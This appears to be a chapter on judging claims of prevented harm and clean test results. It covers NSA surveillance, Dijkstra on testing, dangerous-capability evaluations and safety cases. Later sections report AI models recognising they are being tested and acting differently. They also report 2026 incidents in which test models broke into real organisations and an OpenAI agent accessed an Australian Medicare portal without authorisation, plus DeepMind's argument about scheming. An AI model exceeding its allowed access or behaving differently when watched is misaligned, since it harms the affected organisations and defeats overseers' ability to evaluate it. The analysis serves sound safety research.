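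A week later the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, defended the phone programme in the Senate. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA surveillance foiled 'dozens' of terror plots, agency chief says* (2013) reported his claim that it had foiled "dozens" of attacks on American soil. On 18 June he told a House committee that the two programmes together had helped to prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events" in over 20 countries. Only ten were threats to the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2013). He gave the number as 54 in Baltimore the next week. Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reports his breakdown as 42 disrupted plots and 12 people who had given terrorist groups material support. Thirteen cases had a link to the United States, 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and five in Africa.

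The claim grew as people repeated it. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) quotes an NSA chart in which the agency claimed only that the programmes had contributed to the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions and had "in many cases" enabled it to disrupt potential attacks. But a slide at one of Alexander's speeches read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". One congressman credited the phone records alone with stopping 54 plots against the United States.

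In October, Alexander agreed with Senator Patrick Leahy that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. He also said the phone database had foiled one plot, or perhaps two, according to The Washington Times (2013). In a transcript on the website emptywheel, Leahy recalls that the NSA's deputy director had named only one case that passed the but-for test.

### The Oversight Board's test

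The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent, bipartisan US agency with five members. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) examines the 12 cases, out of 54, in which the NSA had used the phone records. The Board read classified documents, questioned officials and watched a demonstration of the database. It let the agencies check the facts in a draft of the report, but not the conclusions.

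The Board compared the database with what investigators could have done without it. They could still have asked phone companies for a particular suspect's records, but this might have taken days or longer, and the companies had to keep records for only 18 months. The NSA kept them for five years, and its analysts could start with a suspicious number and almost instantly see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. For each case, the Board asked whether the database's speed, longer history or wider reach had produced a result that targeted requests would not have.

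It sorted the 12 cases by the kind of help the records gave, counting some cases more than once:

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
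| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members dissented.

### Four cases that officials made public

The most serious of the four was a plan to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. An acquaintance told Zazi that investigators had asked about him. Zazi gave up the plan and flew home, where the FBI arrested him a week later.

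The phone records did not reveal Zazi's plot. They supplied a previously unknown phone number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man and did not arrest him until January 2010, so it is hard to see how getting the number quickly could have mattered.

Another claim weakened because the plot was less advanced than it had sounded. MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013) reports an FBI official's statement that surveillance had helped thwart a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. ProPublica found that nobody had been charged with planning such an attack. One of the men involved had compiled a short report from the kind of information found in tourist brochures, and his contact in Yemen tore it up. In January 2014, PCLOB still described the men as convicted for their roles in an early-stage plot. By July, it called the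 plot "abandoned" and said the men had pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda. Arresting them may well have prevented something else, but the NSA can't take credit for stopping a bombing that the plotters had already given up.

David Headley helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks and later plotted against a Danish newspaper. In his case, the phone records only confirmed what the FBI had learned about his calls by other means.

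The case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver, is the best evidence for the phone programme. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of funding the group. But Moalin's number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so agents might have found him anyway. New America's *Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* adds that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip to wiretap him. The case involved $8,500, and prosecutors did not accuse him of planning an attack.

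### Why Section 702 did better

The Board judged the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702 much more favourably. It reviewed about 50 cases, most of them from the list of 54. In about 30, the information collected first alerted the government to an unknown plot or terrorist, and in about 20 it supported an existing investigation. Well over a hundred arrests followed. About 40 of the cases took place entirely abroad, which helps to explain why the list provided so little evidence about a database of American phone calls.

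This difference is not surprising, because under Section 702 analysts start with a particular person they have some reason to watch, and they can read what that person writes. A phone record shows only that two numbers were in contact.

Zazi's plot is strong evidence that reading the courier's email mattered. Investigators found bomb components in New York, Zazi admitted his intent, and the plotters planned to attack within days. The plot is weaker evidence that the government needed Section 702 to read that email. According to an Associated Press investigation cited by ProPublica, the FBI could already monitor accounts linked to terrorists under older laws. The Board accepted that older powers might have been enough in some cases, but replied that each court order often took weeks to obtain, so the government could have watched far fewer people. That is a reasonable argument about capacity,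 but it is a more lenient test than the Board applied to the phone records, where the availability of another method counted heavily against the programme.

### Successes that stay secret

Agencies can reply that their best successes are secret, which is a good objection to studies based on public records. New America examined 225 people whom the US had charged with terrorism since the September 11 attacks and whom it linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology. It found that the phone programme had helped to start at most four of the cases (1.8%), presumably those of Moalin and the three men convicted with him. In *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, Wittes (2014) objected that American criminal cases are the wrong place to look for the achievements of a foreign intelligence agency. A successful operation abroad may never reach an American court, and when one does, prosecutors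 usually present the FBI's evidence and leave out the NSA's tip.

The public records also have large gaps. New America could link 7.5% of its cases to NSA surveillance of any kind, but it could not tell what had started another 28%. If NSA surveillance had started all of those, its share would rise to about 35%.

Secrecy is a much weaker defence against the Board's findings, because the Board had access to classified files. The intelligence agencies also chose the 54 cases themselves, to show that the programmes worked. The absence of any plot foiled by the phone records is therefore more telling than it would be in a random sample of investigations, which might have missed the successes.

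### Help that is not decisive

Intelligence can also be useful without being essential. The Board agreed that analysts combine many sources and can rarely say that one of them stopped an attack. If either of two sources would have been enough on its own, neither passes the but-for test. But the Board was deciding whether to keep one programme while the others continued, so it was right to ask what that programme added.

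A second source can also make investigators more confident in the first. The phone records probably added little confidence, because the NSA's database and the FBI's targeted requests both drew on phone companies' records, and a second copy of a record is weak confirmation of the first.

Officials also valued the database for showing that a foreign plot had no American participants. Just Security cites two examples from testimony. After the Boston Marathon bombing, the government quickly established that there was no larger plot involving New York, and during threats to US embassies in 2013 it found no connected threat at home. Such findings can save investigators' time, but a presidential review group warned that the database held only some of the records of a few phone companies. If it held a third of the relevant records, a search would miss a suspect's only American contact two times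 in three. Finding nothing would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a suspect with no American contact as for a suspect with one.

Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of the dissenting members, thought the Board had undervalued this kind of help. She also asked how much the programme reduced privacy if other powers could do nearly everything it did. It is fair to judge the loss of privacy against the same counterfactual as the benefits. The database probably still intruded more than those other powers, since targeted requests leave most people's records with their phone companies. Even Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, in its existing form, justified the risks to privacy.

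### The burglar alarm

Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, argued that the main benefit of the phone database was having it available in an emergency, and that its value might not become clear until the next large plot. Some officials compared it to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet.

The Board answered that the database had given no warning of three attempted attacks: the New York subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day, and the car bomb in Times Square. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an alarm with a 63% chance of detecting each attack would still miss three in a row about one time in 20. The case files are better evidence. They show investigators using the database in real emergencies and learning little they needed.

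The NSA could also have tested its searches without waiting for another plot. For each plot that came to light in some other way, it could have taken the phone numbers that were under suspicion beforehand and checked whether a search would have led to the plotters. Frequent successes would have supported Brand's argument far better than an appeal to future emergencies.

Brand's main example was September 11. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, without knowing that he was in San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker. A database of American calls could have revealed where he was, but the government could also have asked phone companies who was calling the safe house, since the NSA knew its number. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but it didn't tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. Another clue might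 have led someone to act, but the agencies had already missed several chances and could easily have missed another.

### Attackers who give up

A precaution may discourage people from planning attacks at all, leaving no file to examine. This can happen, since Zazi abandoned his plan once he knew he was being watched. But the phone programme was secret until June 2013, so it could hardly have deterred anyone by itself before then. Terrorists may have avoided phones because they feared surveillance in general, but they would have feared it without the database too.

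DVIDS's *NSA Chief* reports that Alexander also pointed to 12 years of relative safety since September 11. Supporters of any other security measure in place during those years could cite the same record.

### Questions for an auditor

Officials can overclaim a benefit that nobody can observe as easily as the public can overlook it, and secrecy makes their claims harder to correct. An auditor who is asked to accept that a measure prevented harm should therefore ask:

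- What was the harm, and how close was it? An assembled bomb and an idle conversation about a target should not each count as one foiled attack.
- What does the total count? Plots, suspects and useful reports are different things, and one event can produce several of each.
- How much of the total belongs to this measure? A combined figure for two programmes can hide the fact that one of them did almost nothing.
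- When did the measure contribute? Information that arrives after the arrests can't have stopped that attack, though it may help to stop another.
- What would probably have happened without this measure if all the others had stayed in place? If the answer is "the same", would it still be the same if a backup failed?
- Who chose the cases, and where are the failures? A list of successes leaves out the attacks that the measure missed and the time that people wasted on its false leads.
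- Has anyone independent read the original evidence?
- What result would persuade the measure's supporters that it doesn't work?

These questions are much easier to answer if people keep records as they go. The intelligence agencies compiled their list of 54 cases only after Snowden's leaks, when they already had programmes to defend. Brand and Cook both wanted regular reviews instead, and Cook asked the agencies to develop measures of how much each programme adds to the others.

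## Tests that find nothing

Engineers can test a system for dangers before anyone relies on it, instead of waiting to learn from an accident or a foiled attack. A test can show that a system has a fault, but if it finds none, the system may have no fault or the test may have missed one.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of this problem in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

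### Dijkstra's multiplier

His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. Each took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The computer would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right.

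Testers can try a random sample instead. If the circuit gets one multiplication in a million wrong, scattered at random, three million trials have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But if it goes wrong only when the first number has one particular value, the same number of trials has about a 2% chance of revealing it. Users who often need that value will then often get wrong answers from a circuit that passed its tests.

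Dijkstra concluded that engineers have to look inside the mechanism and argue from how it works. He wanted programmers to structure their programs so that such an argument was possible, and thought this mattered more as programs grew. If each of N parts has a probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. If a program has 1,000 parts and each is 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct.

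*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because safety also depends on how the components and the people using them interact. One example is a new subsystem on Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

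Still, Dijkstra's "never" is too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, if a function has few enough possible inputs, testers can try them all. A test that covers far fewer inputs can still be good evidence that a fault is absent if it would probably have found that fault.

### When finding nothing is informative

Suppose a test never raises a false alarm, and let d be the chance that it finds a fault if there is one. A clean result is then certain if there is no fault, and has a probability of 1 − d if there is. Bayes' rule gives

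odds of no fault afterwards = odds beforehand × 1 / (1 − d)

| Chance that the test finds a fault (d) | A clean result multiplies the odds of "no fault" by | Confidence in "no fault", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 53% |

Several weak tests can together act as a strong one if they miss different faults. If three independent tests each catch half of all faults and all three find nothing, the odds that there is no fault rise eightfold. Running one of those tests three times may add nothing to the first result, since it may miss the same fault each time.

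The value of d also depends on the fault. A pressure test that would almost certainly reveal a large crack in a boiler may miss a small one, so a clean result can be strong evidence that the boiler has no large cracks and still be nearly worthless for ruling out small ones. Testers can estimate d by planting faults and counting how many the test finds. Without a check like this, people who report a clean result are also guessing how good their test is.

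### Why an AI model may fail a test

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer. A model that succeeds at such a task clearly has the capability, but a failure is much harder to interpret. The tester may have worded the request badly, or chosen a task that also requires some other skill the model lacks.

The tester may also have made too few attempts. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. Someone who can try 1,000 times, and can tell when an answer is right, will almost certainly succeed.

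Models also fail tests of dangerous abilities because companies train them to refuse dangerous requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards. A model that refuses may still have the ability, which matters if someone steals the model or gets round its safeguards. Testing without safeguards rules out refusal as the reason for a failure, but Bowen and colleagues say the result is still only a lower bound on the risk, because testers can't always draw out everything a model can do.

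They found that companies rarely published both kinds of test. Meta published one sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, saying that it had not detected meaningful "uplift", or extra ability to do harm. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on. In Meta's separate security tests, models supposedly "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

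*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) generalizes Dijkstra's point. Unlike most AI researchers, who try to show what a system can do, safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do. A score of 99.9% would be excellent for most purposes, but a safety researcher would learn more from the 0.1% of cases that failed. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose model is safe, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited.

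Showing that an AI model is safe is harder than showing that Waymo's cars are. Waymo's past miles are a reasonable sample of its future ones because other drivers aren't looking for ways to make its cars crash. Some users of an AI model deliberately look for its failures. If one request in a million gets a dangerous answer, a random sample of requests can show that ordinary users will hardly ever see one, but someone who has learned which request works can use it every time.

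Navaie still sees value in testing. Drug trials can't cover every kind of patient either, yet standards for running and reporting them have made claims about medicines more reliable. For AI safety research, Navaie proposes standards that include publishing null results and having an independent team try to break any major safety claim. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

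### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Even a capable model is dangerous only if people can use what it tells them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could not use AI.

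Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The difference was not statistically significant, and this could easily be misreported as a finding that AI doesn't help novices.

But the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

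The trial was so imprecise because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Nine people finished, four with AI and five without. That split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds of finishing, which is weak evidence against a doubling. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

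The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had enabled half of novices to complete the core tasks, we would expect about 38 of the 77 to have finished, but only four did.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the task of growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, which just missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because people who get stuck early are behind at every later step.)

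The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that AI helps. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they planned. Still, a modest benefit fits the results as a whole better than no benefit.

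The trial is also weak evidence about other users or newer models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist might have got much more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

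### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed and large enough test can mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Unlike a boiler undergoing a pressure test, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and the reasoning it writes out before acting may show this.

Navaie suggests that passing a test may be evidence that a model is hiding something, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time, with occasional accidental failures, while an openly dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a dangerous model that conceals its behaviour passes 99% of the time. A pass is then good evidence against open danger, since it favours "safe" over "openly dangerous" by nearly 5 to 1. But it barely helps distinguish a safe model from a concealing one, since it favours "concealing" over "safe" by only 1.04 to 1.

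Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 2026 Anthropic used a simulation to replay an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems. Two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. Whenever they took such actions, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the replay shows about real situations.

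The newer models might have stopped if the targets had been real, in which case the replay exaggerates the danger. That is only partly reassuring, because a model can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had concluded that the real internet was part of a simulation.

### Breaches that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that incident and two others. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it believed had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the environment, the models could reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

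The earliest of these breaches happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed until July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, and by the following day it had found all three incidents. The two organisations it could reach at first had detected nothing. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic acknowledged it could have done more to review its logs.

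Before Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, it would have reported no breaches in them. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the breach rate at about one in 47,000 runs. The review found breaches in six runs, or one in 23,500, so the true rate was at least twice that limit. The limit was wrong because the rule assumes that someone would have noticed a breach, and nobody had been looking for one.

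OpenAI also took nearly three months to find and report a breach in Australia. One of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages released to parliament:

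| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |

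The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI explained the gap between August and September by saying it had been validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

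The breach seems to have done little harm. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, but this is another null result and depends on how well OpenAI looked. The defence minister, Richard Marles, gave a better reason to believe it when he said the portal held only aggregated statistics and no patients' medical histories. Like Dijkstra, he argued from what was inside the system, so his reason doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the agent did.

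Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. On 31 July, a list of all publicly known break-ins by AI models would have included Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's report, but not the Medicare portal, which had been breached six weeks earlier. If incidents often take two or three months to come to light, a clean record over the latest two or three months is very little evidence of safety. The real delays may be even longer, because we can measure them only for incidents that someone eventually found.

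Late discovery can also create a false trend. Jose and Thomas quote Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, who called the Medicare breach a significant escalation from similar recent incidents. It may well have been more serious, but it happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show that such incidents were getting worse over the summer. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. Many of the disclosures from July to September therefore reflect companies looking harder, and we can't tell from them how fast the danger was growing.

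A company can test how far to trust its clean record by staging harmless breaches and counting how many its staff report. If they report 15 of 20, three real incidents on file suggest about four in total, provided the real ones are no harder to spot than the staged ones. If they report none, the clean record is no evidence of safety. In spring 2026, one staged breach could have shown Anthropic that it was not watching its tests closely enough, months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

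## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes it before anyone has been hurt, and in some industries may not start work until a regulator has accepted it. Without such a rule, people who are worried about a system usually have to show that it is dangerous, and the operator can go ahead if nobody objects. For example, when Frances Kelsey reviewed thalidomide, American law made drug approval automatic unless the FDA objected.

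### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible as well as structured, which means that a critic has to be able to attack them. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, use the example of a mobile robot in a warehouse. A fragment of its safety case might look like this (the details are invented):

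| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this warehouse, the robot will hit someone less than once in 100 years |
| Argument | It will hit someone only if its emergency stop fails when a person steps in front of it |
| Evidence | Engineers tested the emergency stop 3,000 times and it never failed |
| Doubt | All the tests took place on a dry floor |

Once the argument is on paper, anyone can check whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim, and here it isn't. By the rule of three, 3,000 successful stops support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If someone steps in front of the robot once a day, that could still mean a collision about every three years. To support the claim, the engineers would need about 110,000 stops without a failure.

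Safety engineers call a doubt a "defeater" if it could overturn the conclusion. The robot's makers could answer the doubt about dry floors by testing on wet ones or lowering the robot's top speed. They could also narrow the claim to dry warehouses.

Gleirscher and Kugele distinguish arguments about the product from arguments about the process, such as the claim that the makers followed a certain standard. Arguments about process are usually weaker, because a team can follow every rule and still build a robot that can't stop in time to avoid a moving person.

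British regulation defines "safe enough" by requiring operators to reduce each risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a case reaches court, the operator has to prove that it met this standard.

### Piper Alpha

Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas after a fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift started the pump without knowing this, and gas escaped and exploded. The platform had a system of work permits that should have prevented this. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that managers had taken the absence of reported problems with the permits as a sign that all was well.

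Cullen recommended in 1990 that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and regulations made this compulsory two years later. British nuclear sites and large chemical works already had to produce something similar. The older offshore rules had mostly specified what equipment operators had to install. Now each operator had to work out how its platform could kill people and explain why its precautions were enough.

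Showing that this made platforms safer also requires showing that it prevented harm. No British platform has had a fire on that scale since, but Britain had only one such disaster in roughly its first two decades of offshore production. If that rate had continued, there would have been about a 15% chance of no such disaster in the next 38 years.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The Nimrod's recently completed safety case should have identified this hazard.

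Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the loss of the Nimrod for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it. He found that the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so treated the work as paperwork. They rated a fire in that part of the aircraft as improbable. He also found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented its work as finished while about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

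The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were some evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed during that time. Engineers had added air-to-air refuelling equipment long after it entered service, so its earlier flights were no evidence of how dangerous that equipment was to use. There had also been a near miss in November 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

An accepted safety case is evidence of safety only if reviewers are less likely to accept a case for a dangerous system than for a safe one. Suppose they reject 80% of the cases for dangerous systems and 10% of those for safe ones. A safe system's case is then 4.5 times as likely to be accepted (0.9/0.2). If the people writing the cases assume the system is safe and the reviewers accept everything, the ratio is 1, and acceptance is no evidence of safety. It can also do harm, because people who might have kept looking for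 hazards believe somebody has already looked.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their authors would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the aircraft well.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies developing the most capable AI models be able to explain why those models are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*). Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

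Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had the right goals, which would be harder. It argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarises the argument in two steps:

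1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first step with published research and its own analysis of possible threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real ones.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows. For the second step, we only need to show that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Suppose we are 80% sure that it lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If those judgements are independent, we should be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But both judgements depend on the model failing tests, and the tests might share a flaw that made it look less able than it was. In that case,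 our confidence could be little more than 80%.

Doubts about the two steps also add up. If we are 90% confident in the first step and 96% confident in the second, the argument can guarantee only 86% confidence in its conclusion. Even perfect tests would raise that only to 90%, because they don't reduce the doubt about the first step.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers spent about a day a week each on DeepMind's safety case for three months, and published their findings in April 2026. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise hardly involved. They praised the clear structure of the argument and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests. They also looked for information that engineers in other industries would expect to find in a safety case:

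| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| The decision that the case supports | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research |
| The harm that it rules out | DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" |
| The system that it covers | This could be the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards |
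| Where the system will run | "Internal deployment" might include all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| How long the case stays valid | DeepMind gave no period and did not say what observation would invalidate the case |
| The underlying analysis of hazards | DeepMind had not published any |

Some of these gaps may exist only in the published version, since the reviewers had no access to internal documents.

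The missing definition of severe harm made the first step of the argument hard to test. The reviewers adopted their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Then they looked for counterexamples to one of DeepMind's premises, that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. (DeepMind had inferred from this premise that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth.)

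Two software failures caused large losses without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

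Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's update meets their definition, but it might not meet one that DeepMind had used elsewhere, harm to humanity as a whole. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that pursues its own goals. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single change can do severe damage before anyone reacts, which is enough to make the premise doubtful. DeepMind had described its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example, only an analogy with human employees.

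The safety case's lack of an expiry date matters more for an AI model than for most machines. The argument relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but developers are working to give later models this ability because it makes them more useful. The reviewers recommended that a safety case specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

They also recommended that outside reviewers make their own list of ways a system could cause harm, compare it with the developer's, and then check every step of the argument for defeaters. Two of them tried to use the likelihood ratio to weigh the test results, asking whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim were true or false. The exercise helped them examine the evidence, but its results were not directly useful. This is unsurprising, because nobody had good figures for how often a capable model would fail such tests.

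### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, criticised one of the company's blog posts for putting the burden of proof on people who worry about AI. He thought the post implied that they needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted, and that without it the company could keep releasing models (Fortune, 2025).

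OpenAI later acted on evidence that was far from overwhelming. In December 2025, Coulton's *OpenAI* reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. The evidence was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, but it and the Hugging Face attack contributed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it studied smaller ones and checked its safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

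The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer runs a test that would detect the ability 90% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. On this evidence, the developer can release the model if critics have to prove danger, but must wait if it has to show that the chance is below 1%.

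The right threshold for release depends on how bad wrongly releasing a model would be compared with wrongly delaying it. If it would be 100 times as bad, the developer should wait whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%. Being unable to rule out a danger is not enough to justify a precaution permanently, because no finite amount of testing can rule a danger out completely, so the precaution would never end. Someone has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to lift it.

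Navaie thinks the evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse, but does not propose a figure such as aviation's one in a billion. AI has no record like aviation's from which to calculate a base rate, and the systems keep changing.

The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer looks for danger. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can gain from weak tests, because a danger that nobody has found won't delay a release. A developer that has to show its model is safe has a reason to pay for better tests, because it can't release the model without enough evidence. The drawback is the kind of delay that critics of the FDA complain about.

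### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

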